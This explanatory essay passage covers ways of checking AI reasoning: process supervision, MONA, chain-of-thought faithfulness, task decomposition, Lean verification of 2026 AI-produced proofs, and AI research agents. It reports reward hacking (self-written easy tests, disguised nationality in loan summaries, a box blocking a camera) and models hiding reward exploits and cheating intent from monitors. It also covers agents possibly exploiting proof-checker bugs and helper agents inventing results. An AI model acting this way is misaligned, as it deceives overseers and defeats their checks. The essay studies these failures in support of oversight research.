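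Some newer methods use steps without rewarding them directly. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need*, a reward model finds the lowest-scoring step of a finished solution, and the original model rewrites everything from that step onward. The original model doesn't train on those scores, so it has less opportunity to learn to exploit them. *STRIDE* (2026) trains a checker to turn the final result into written comments on every step, which give the model more information than a single number can.

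### Grading proofs

Outcome rewards require an outcome to check, and a proof usually has none apart from its steps. A proposed proof can be worthless even when the theorem is known to be true. So DeepSeek returned to checking the reasoning itself in DeepSeekMath-V2, published in November 2025.

DeepSeek trained one model to read a proof, list its problems and grade it 0, ½ or 1. A grader rewarded only for the right grade could invent the problems it lists, so DeepSeek trained another model to check that they were real. The model that writes proofs was rewarded partly for its proof's grade and partly for assessing its own work accurately, so admitting a mistake was better than hiding it. As the proofs improved, DeepSeek spent more computation on grading the difficult ones and used the results to retrain the grader. Using a lot of computation per problem, the system solved five of the six problems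 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition.

DeepSeek had earlier complained that a judge needs constant retraining, and this method addresses that by including the retraining. The writer and the grader could still come to miss the same errors, since the grader's later training labels also come from models.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) applies step checking to longer proofs and gives the checking model unusually strict instructions. It has to split the proof into the smallest possible deductions, and every sentence with mathematical content must appear word for word in at least one of them, so that no awkward sentence gets lost in the splitting. Each deduction then receives one of three labels:

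- *Verified* requires an exact statement of every fact the deduction uses, with a proof or a precise source.
- *Flawed* requires a specific, explicit flaw.
- *Open* is the default for everything else.

The checker is not allowed to fix a bad step by substituting a different argument, or to search for an obscure paper just to make the proof work. These rules matter because a capable model can often find a way to repair a gap and may then overlook that the author never did. The *open* label also lets the checker withhold a verdict on a step it can't settle. Such a checker wouldn't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, but it might leave the relevant steps open instead of accepting them.

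*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three errors a checker can make, which are accepting a flawed solution, rejecting a correct one, and noticing that a solution is flawed but blaming the wrong step. The last error hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether to rely on the solution. But in doubly-efficient debate it would cause the judge to miss the flaw, because the judge looks only at the step that the critic names.

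### Rewarding approval instead of results

Uesato and colleagues argued for process supervision on grounds of safety as well as better reasoning. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction might gradually steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own, the reward for an action doesn't depend on how it later changes their preferences, so training gives the assistant no incentive to change them.

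Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this argument into a training method in *MONA* (January 2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn plans whose rewards come many steps later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer may think far ahead when deciding what to approve, but the action's later results do not affect the credit it receives.

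Suppose one AI system chooses the benchmark used to measure the two-point gain and then trains the classifiers. If its reward is the size of the final gain, it will learn to choose benchmarks that make the new method look better than it is. Under MONA, its reward for choosing a benchmark depends only on how the overseer rates that choice before seeing any results.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three small settings where ordinary training goes wrong:

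- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it for passing its own tests, so it learned to write easy ones.
- **Loans.** A model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, with a reward for matching past decisions that favoured certain nationalities. Ordinary training taught it to pass on the applicant's nationality in the summary in disguised form.
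- **Boxes.** A simple agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. It learned to block the camera with a box so that it could push in more.

MONA prevented the trick in all three, even though the overseer couldn't detect it. MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single action, such as writing one test that only looks thorough. The protection also disappears if the overseer bases approval on later results, because the system can then earn approval by influencing those results.

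The drawback is that the system can't discover a good plan by trying it. It isn't rewarded for the first move unless the overseer already sees that move's value, however well the plan would have worked. Steven Byrnes raised this objection to process supervision in general in a 2023 essay. He agreed that it removes one source of dangerous behaviour, but thought it would reduce capability so much that developers would be tempted to abandon it. Uesato and colleagues describe a similar problem in chip design. A system can improve a chip's layout by measuring its power use and area, whereas judging each design step takes detailed expert knowledge.

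How much capability MONA loses depends on how often overseers can recognise a good step they wouldn't have thought of. The three test settings provide little evidence about this, because the researchers knew in advance what good behaviour looked like. The loss may be largest in research, where people want AI systems to find approaches nobody has thought of yet.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

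Process supervision doesn't check a network's internal workings, so the written reasoning may accurately describe how the network produced the answer or may only sound plausible.

DeepSeek also shaped R1's written reasoning to suit readers. People rewrote samples of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, and a language model used these as examples to rewrite more, which people then checked. As a result, R1 tends to use "I" in its reasoning, while R1-Zero often used "we" or avoided pronouns. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users". *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* notes that a reward for keeping to one language, used to make the reasoning more readable, slightly lowered the model's performance.

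*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how much models leave out of their written reasoning. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in their reward on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

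Written reasoning can still be very informative. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a monitor caught more cheating on programming tasks if it read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. They then trained the model to write reasoning that looked good by penalising any that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it, so its reasoning lost the evidence that had made it worth reading.

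Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that it is much harder for a model to hide its reasoning when a task is too difficult to solve without writing things down. A model can easily use a hint about a multiple-choice question without mentioning it, because this takes no written working, but it might need to write a lot to plan the sabotage of a long experiment.

If a checker has confirmed every line of a proof or calculation, it doesn't matter whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones. The real reason does matter when a model leaves 45 of 50 pairs of classifiers out of a paper and writes that their training was unstable. Instability may be a good reason to exclude them, but the model may have done so because those runs showed no gain. Its explanation alone doesn't reveal this, so the checker would have to find out whether the model also excludes unstable runs that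 favour the new method.

### A million moves without an error

Decomposition can also help a system carry out a task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In an earlier study, models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

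Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate call of a language model:

1. The call receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or in the wrong format.
3. It repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call.

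The system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong and the errors are independent, requiring a three-vote lead lets a wrong move win about once in a billion moves. Requiring only a two-vote lead would let one win about once in a million moves, which would probably spoil the run.

The vote works because each call makes only one move, so correct answers match exactly. If each call made 500 moves with a 1% chance of error on each, fewer than 1% of answers would be entirely correct, and it could take a very long time to get three that agree.

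The errors were not fully independent. Over the full puzzle, the first two answers were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting, although in a trial on 10,000 positions two runs never went wrong on the same one. Discarding suspicious answers helped most with these shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive.

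### What the puzzle supplied in advance

MAKER's success depended on several features of the puzzle. People already knew a strategy for solving it, and Meyerson and colleagues put that strategy in every prompt. The position of the disks fits into a few lines and contains everything the next call needs. Given the strategy, each position has one correct next move. Before starting, the researchers could therefore measure the model's error rate on a sample of moves and calculate how large a lead they needed.

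They say the experiment tests execution (following a plan) rather than insight (finding one). They chose the puzzle to test whether language models can stay reliable over a very long task, though an ordinary program could solve it in a few lines. In a first attempt to go further, they had agents propose ways to split long multiplications and vote on the proposals. They call the results promising, but leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split this way.

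In the example of the two-point gain, MAKER's method would suit the clearly defined tasks in step 4, such as starting each training run with the right settings and copying its accuracy into a table. It would help much less with choosing the benchmark in step 2, where copies of a model may share a bias. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* that voting assumes the most common answer is right.

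MAKER also chose moves by voting, without checking them against the rules, although a simple program could have done that. Copies of an untrusted model might all vote for the same harmful step. Meyerson and colleagues expect small tasks to make this harder, because each agent sees little of the whole and people can restrict and audit what it does. That seems reasonable for moving disks, but in less restricted work, outputs that look harmless alone can do harm together, as when a secret is split into a key and a coded message.

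### Splits that a program can check

On most tasks, someone still has to work out how to split the task into steps. Yang and colleagues' survey distinguishes splits that people fix in advance, such as designing, writing and testing a program, from splits that a model generates for each question. Fixed splits are predictable but can't adapt to an unusual problem. Models can adapt, but they sometimes skip a necessary subtask or add an irrelevant one, and an early mistake affects everything after it.

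Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFY-RL*, measured how often such splits go wrong in a field that has exact rules, finding derivatives in calculus. To differentiate sin(*x*²), the chain rule needs the derivative of the inner part, *x*². This is 2*x*, and the full answer is 2*x* cos(*x*²). A program can therefore test whether *x*² is a proper subproblem of sin(*x*²):

- It must be simpler, with fewer functions nested inside each other.
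- Its solution must appear in the solution of the original problem.
- A rule of calculus must connect the two.

When a language model proposed the subproblems, 21.6% failed at least one test. The most common fault, in 11.3% of cases, was a subproblem whose solution didn't help solve the original problem. These were short problems with a precise definition of a good split. The failure rate could well be higher for a research question, where nobody has such a definition and a bad split is harder to notice.

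Qasim and colleagues used the calculus rules to break 50 hard problems into 847 training problems, then trained small models on them from easiest to hardest. One model's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 79.6% overall, and from 32% to 68% on the hardest problems. Extra rewards for correct intermediate steps added only 0.4 points, which fits DeepSeek's experience that rewarding final results is usually enough when a program can check them.

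The evidence that verified splits caused the improvement is weak. The 57.0% is the model's score before any training, and Qasim and colleagues report the same score for "no decomposition", so the comparison doesn't show what ordinary training would have achieved. Each difficulty level had only 20 test problems, on which a single run can't score 32% or 68%. Qasim and colleagues also estimate that using the language model's splits would lower the score by about 4.8 points, but they calculated this by multiplying the failure rate by the total gain, not by training a model on those splits.

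Some splits made by Qasim and colleagues' rules fail the first of the three tests, despite their claim that every split passes all three. Their measure of difficulty ignores multiplication, so sin(*x*) × *e*ˣ counts as no harder than sin(*x*) alone. The product rule splits sin(*x*) × *e*ˣ into sin(*x*) and *e*ˣ, and neither is simpler than the product by that measure, so both fail the first test.

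### Splitting up the control of a phone

Tasks on a phone have no such rules, but a program can often test whether the phone ended up in the right state. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that operates Android apps, for example to add a calendar event. The system divides the work among five agents. One plans the subgoals, one tracks them, one records what is on the screen, one decides what to do next, and one turns decisions into taps and typing. Most of the researchers work for Minitap, the company that makes the system.

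On 90 tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, an early version succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% when a single agent did all the work with nearly all the same tools. On a second benchmark, made up of short tasks on a single screen, splitting the work among five agents brought no benefit. The five agents succeeded 70.2% of the time and the single agent 78.2%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the five cost about two thirds more per task.

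So splitting seems to help with long tasks, as it did in the Towers of Hanoi, but the reason is less clear. Favreau and colleagues divided the work partly because they thought that keeping plans and records of past actions in one long conversation would confuse a single agent. When they later classified 105 failures of a simpler single-agent system, they found no clear case of such confusion. In ten failures, the agent lost track of what it had already done. Far more often, it misread the screen or kept repeating an action that didn't work.

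The system's checks on individual steps made little measurable difference. One check read typed text back from the screen and compared it with what the agent had meant to type. It found 14 mismatches in 387 comparisons, but the agent then entered the correct text in only two of the 14 cases. Removing either this check or the final check on whether the system had met its goal didn't change the success rate by a statistically significant amount. After 27 rounds of changes, including stricter checks of the goal, a later version succeeded 98.0% of the time, but Favreau and colleagues didn't repeat their tests of the separate parts on that version.

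They also replaced the agents' strong model with a much weaker one. Doing this for every agent except the one that decides what to do next made no significant difference, but when that agent used the weaker model too, success fell to 10.0%. Dividing the work made four of the five jobs easy enough for the weaker model, but left most of the difficulty in deciding what to do next, and those decisions would also be the hardest to check.

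## Mathematics, where a program can check every step

An AI system that proves theorems has to decide what to do next, such as which intermediate result to aim for. People may find those decisions very hard to judge, but they don't need to, because a program can check every inference in the finished proof. A bad decision along the way only wastes time. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems with proofs checked this way, including one proof that nobody can yet explain from beginning to end.

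### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which usually takes far too many steps for a person to check. Lean users save work by building on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

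A very short example, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, proves that if "*A* and *B*" is true, then so is "*B* and *A*":

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The first line is the statement and the second is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "*A* and *B*" as a pair, with a proof of *A* followed by a proof of *B*. It treats a proof of "if *X*, then *Y*" as a function that turns any proof of *X* into a proof of *Y*. The function here takes a pair, *a* and *b*, and returns them in the opposite order. The statement requires the result to be a proof of *B* followed by a proof of *A*, so Lean checks that *b* proves *B* and *a* proves *A*. If the author had forgotten to swap them, the first part would prove *A* instead of *B*, and Lean would reject the proof.

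Longer proofs need more rules, but applying each rule is just as mechanical. A small program inside Lean, the *kernel*, does this checking. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in the lecture notes *Lean*, describe the design as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A user could replace the second line of the example with the command `by grind`, which searches for a proof. The search program can be complicated and full of bugs, because the kernel still has to check the proof it produces. The finished proof is a certificate, so the kernel can check it in the same way if a language model wrote it.

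The kernel can have bugs too. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found a number of them in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026, when AI models had become very good at finding bugs. Some users worried that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people.

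Adding more AI judges to a panel helps little because they tend to make the same mistakes. Adding independent proof checkers should help more, since applying a rule of logic takes no judgement and a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another. But the checkers all implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic would affect them all. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false statement. This proof relies on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, instead of Lean's logic.

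### What Lean checked in 2026

People used to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and half a million lines, according to Hales. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

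On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

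Around 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London notes in the Xena Project's *“…and the proof is checked in Lean”* (2026) that the three withdrawn manuscripts had none. Lean's kernel would normally reject a proof with a mistake like a wrong sign, because some later line would no longer follow. Still, three withdrawals are too few to measure how much more reliable the manuscripts with code are.

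The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends far more on the kernel. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the function's zeros lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had developed with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, with no comments or accompanying paper. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which had run past 250,000 pages. He wrote that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

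Readers therefore couldn't rely on the author's understanding and had no written argument to follow, but they could still check the result quickly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three, both on large computers. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof.

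An ordinary manuscript on the same problem fared very differently. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, also appeared on 20 November. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its going online, several people had used AI models to find what they reported as problems in it.

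Alpöge's Lean code covers the entire argument, from the axioms to the Riemann hypothesis. It also proves four related theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... It doesn't cover the broader families of functions that mathematicians also include under the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis".

In December 2026 another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A single exception, called an exotic sphere, refutes it, and the Lean proof establishes that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) lists claims in the six accompanying papers that the Lean proof leaves out, including that there are infinitely many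 exotic spheres and the exact value of a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant.

The Lean proof also uses a different method from the lead paper. The paper's argument uses Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, to distinguish the spheres, while the Lean proof counts mathematical objects called monopoles. The conjecture is therefore false even if the paper's argument has a gap. Morrison, who helped develop the method behind the lead paper, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that the paper's argument might be nonsense without a Lean proof. Morrison then published a plan for writing one and invited readers to have their AI systems work on it.

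### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. Buzzard gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. It looks right, but natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone trying to correct this might add a condition on the product of *a*, *b* and *c*, and could easily type the wrong symbol:

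| Added condition | What the statement now means | What happens in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| None | A false claim, because of the zeros | No valid proof exists |
| *a* × *b* × *c* > 0 | Fermat's Last Theorem | A valid proof exists but is very long |
| *a* × *b* × *c* < 0 | A claim about no numbers at all | A proof takes a line or two |

People will probably notice a misstatement that makes a theorem false, because nobody can prove the theorem, but if the misstatement makes the theorem too easy, the kernel will still accept a correct proof. An AI system that tries several translations of a difficult theorem until the kernel accepts a proof of one is therefore more likely to end up with a translation that is too easy.

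People need to read only the definitions that the final statement depends on. A strange definition used only inside the proof can't make the theorem false, because the kernel checks everything that follows from it. For the Riemann hypothesis, there was little to read because experts had vetted Mathlib's version before Alpöge's proof appeared. In that version, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor of the form −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The *n* + 1 makes the excluded values start at −2 instead of 0. The statement also excludes 1 because the zeta function normally has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

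A proof's author could also redefine a familiar term so that a trivial result looks like a famous one. To rule this out, the Lean community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

The statement in the Poincaré release, quoted in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), takes more thought. Unlike the usual version of the conjecture, it doesn't require the four-dimensional space to be *compact*, which roughly means that the space doesn't run off to infinity or have points missing. The omission is harmless, but a reader has to know some topology to see why. The statement requires a kind of similarity to the sphere that only compact spaces have, so it still excludes non-compact spaces, which might otherwise provide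 an easy and uninteresting counterexample.

Other statements take far more reading to check. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He considered the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement was right. That is reasonable if the error leaves a group off the list, since the theorem would then be false, but a definition that accidentally let too many groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

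Mistakes of this kind could spread through a shared library, because later authors build on its definitions. Mathlib's maintainers check its definitions by hand, but AI systems now write code much faster than people can read it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

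### When the paper claims more than the code

A correct formal theorem may still differ from the claim in the paper it accompanies. According to the Xena post, of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code verified the papers' main theorems, but a reader who saw them published together might assume it did.

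*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, reports the same problem in the site's own work. Six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but 13 sentences on its pages claimed more than the files proved. This is a failure of the written claim (step 8 in the two-point gain) in a field where the earlier steps are unusually secure.

A formal proof can also reach the paper's conclusion by a different argument. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so Lean hasn't checked the argument in the paper, though this needn't cast doubt on the formal theorem. They also prove that, put informally,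 translating mathematics faithfully into a formal language is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. People can still check a particular translation, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis.

### Axioms, imports and understanding

Lean lets authors add *axioms*, statements that it accepts without proof, and write `sorry` where a proof is missing. Both are useful while work is in progress, but a finished theorem that depends on them is only conditional, and a false axiom would make it possible to prove anything. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. For Alpöge's five main theorems, Sutherland found only the three standard ones, including the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept. He also confirmed that the Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered the results the proof imported.

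Someone then has to run the check, which may take a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Before trying to compile the code, he had isolated it from the rest of his computer, because Lean files can run commands as they compile and untrusted code might delete data. For the Riemann proof, the Lean community ran its independent checkers on an exported file that contained no runnable code.

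None of this shows mathematicians why a theorem is true or whether it matters. A kernel checks a proof of the swap of *A* and *B* the same way it would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that Terence Tao orders recent AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, with readable proofs at one end and Alpöge's at the other. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority." He doesn't consider a theorem something he knows until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

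Friedman is right that accepting Lean's result differs from understanding a proof. But the result comes from a small program that anyone can inspect, and people can compare it with the results of other checkers, so trusting it is much easier to justify than trusting a company or a model. A mathematician who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis in another proof needs only to know that it is true. Extending Alpöge's method requires an explanation that doesn't exist yet.

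### Why the two-point gain has no kernel

Mathematicians agree on what makes a step valid and can write down the rules completely, so checking a step is a crisp task even when the idea behind it is original. The fuzzy steps behind the two-point gain, such as choosing the benchmark, have no such rules.

In Lean, an author can also put `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and someone else can write the proof knowing only the statement and its definitions. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura compares the mathematician to a program manager who designs a project while people around the world "fill the holes". Ought's relay programmers got furthest when someone had left them a self-contained job, and every missing proof in Lean is such a job. Lean also prevents the kind of gap that let duplicate photographs through even though both checks were correct. If a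 lemma requires that no item appears twice, nobody can apply it without proving that none does.

Failed attempts don't weaken a proof. If an AI system tries a million arguments for a fixed statement and only the last one is valid, the theorem is just as certain as if the first had been. So readers don't need to know how many attempts came before a formal proof, as they do with the two-point gain. Famous conjectures have another advantage, because other people chose the question long before anyone had an answer to promote.

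Unlike a proof, the two-point gain also depends on observations. Lean could verify the formula for the margin of error in step 6, but not that the logs are genuine or that the training runs were independent. A formal theorem about the gain would have to assume both, and people would still have to check those assumptions.

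## AI agents doing machine-learning research

Programs can check whether machine-learning code runs and what accuracy a classifier reaches, but no program can check a whole paper the way Lean checks a proof. To grade AI agents' research, some evaluators therefore split the work into small requirements, some measure a score, and others ask experts to judge the finished paper. How capable the agents appear can depend heavily on the method used.

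### Splitting a replication into 8,316 items

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. An agent receives a paper with some clarifications from its authors, and has to write all the code without seeing the authors' code. A fresh computer then runs the agent's code, which helps graders tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

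Each paper has a *rubric*, a tree of requirements that one of the paper's authors helped to write. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Below it is a requirement for each contribution, and below those are more specific ones, for example that the agent has trained a certain model with the stated settings. The researchers kept splitting until they thought an expert who knew the paper could judge each item in under 15 minutes. The 8,316 items at the bottom are of three kinds:

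- Code items ask whether the program appears to implement part of the method correctly.
- Execution items ask whether a particular experiment ran.
- Result items ask whether the output matches a finding in the paper.

Each item scores 0 or 1, and each higher-level requirement gets a weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose an agent tries to replicate the two-point gain in image classification, with code counting for 40% of the score, execution for 30% and results for 30%. If the code is right and every experiment runs, but the new method is no better than the old one, the agent scores 70% without having replicated the claim. This average is a reasonable measure of progress, but a poor guide to whether someone can rely on the result, because that may require every item to pass.

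The rubric also doesn't assess the original paper's choice of question, benchmark and runs to report, so an agent that faithfully reproduces an unfair comparison gets full marks. Each rubric took weeks to write, with help from someone who knew how the research had turned out. Nobody could write one in the same detail for a new project, where the results of early experiments determine which later ones are worth doing.

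A cheaper version of the test grades only the code items, without running anything. OpenAI's o1 (2024) scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one, and its scores on the two were only weakly correlated (0.48). Starace and colleagues note that people can't fully determine whether code is correct just by reading it. Later work such as *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) has used the cheaper version, so the scores it reports don't show whether the code would have produced the right results.

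An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the researchers used a language model, which cost about $66 per attempt and agreed with human graders on 83% of items. When item grades are averaged, wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. If an attempt instead had to pass all of 100 items, a judge with an independent 17% chance of wrongly failing each good item would approve a perfect attempt less than once in 100 million times.

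In the main experiment, from April 2025, the best agent scored 21.0%. The 24.4% for o1 came from a second setup that kept agents from finishing early. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people with or studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because agents have become much better at reproducing published research. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) used rubrics to grade newer models on their research organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. These tasks are too different from PaperBench for a direct comparison.

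### Good engineering, rejected papers

People who have spent months on a research question can judge an answer to it without a rubric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how a model for tabular data can detect that new data differ in kind from the data it was given before. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

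Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

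Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human authors started with. But they tested these on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when the results looked weak. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never tried a new one.

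Instead, it argued that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. It had tried only a few signals from inside the model, and the reviewer called the conclusion "a huge leap". A careful checker would have found this error in the written claim. The decision to stop looking for a better approach is harder to catch, because it leaves no experiment to check.

The agents also responded poorly to criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the paper. This copy never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents gave too much weight to one more lenient outside reviewing tool, which recommended accepting early drafts. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

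Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more convincing. Helper agents invented or misstated results five times, but the agent in charge noticed each time. So someone who checked the code, logs and figures one by one would probably have approved most of them. As with the phone-control system, most of the difficulty was deciding what to do next.

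The study covered two questions. The reviewers had already answered both in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the model made many of the same mistakes, although it found a realistic dataset. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

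Newer models may well do better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

Blind peer review would avoid some of these biases, but it is unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, reported all four of their attempts to have AI agents produce a paper. Three failed, and the fourth got into a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Someone who heard only about the fourth would think much more highly of the system.

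### Giving agents a score to improve

Agents tend to do better when people give them a score to improve. In 2026 Wen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, had several agents work in parallel on better methods for *weak-to-strong training*, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's judgements. This is a stand-in for people training systems more capable than themselves. A program scored each method by how well the stronger model performed afterwards. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did better than people in a limited comparison.

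People had already chosen the score, so the agents didn't have to decide what to measure. In choosing it, people also had to judge whether success on these tasks is any evidence about how to supervise a system whose answers nobody can check, which is the least clearly defined part of the project.

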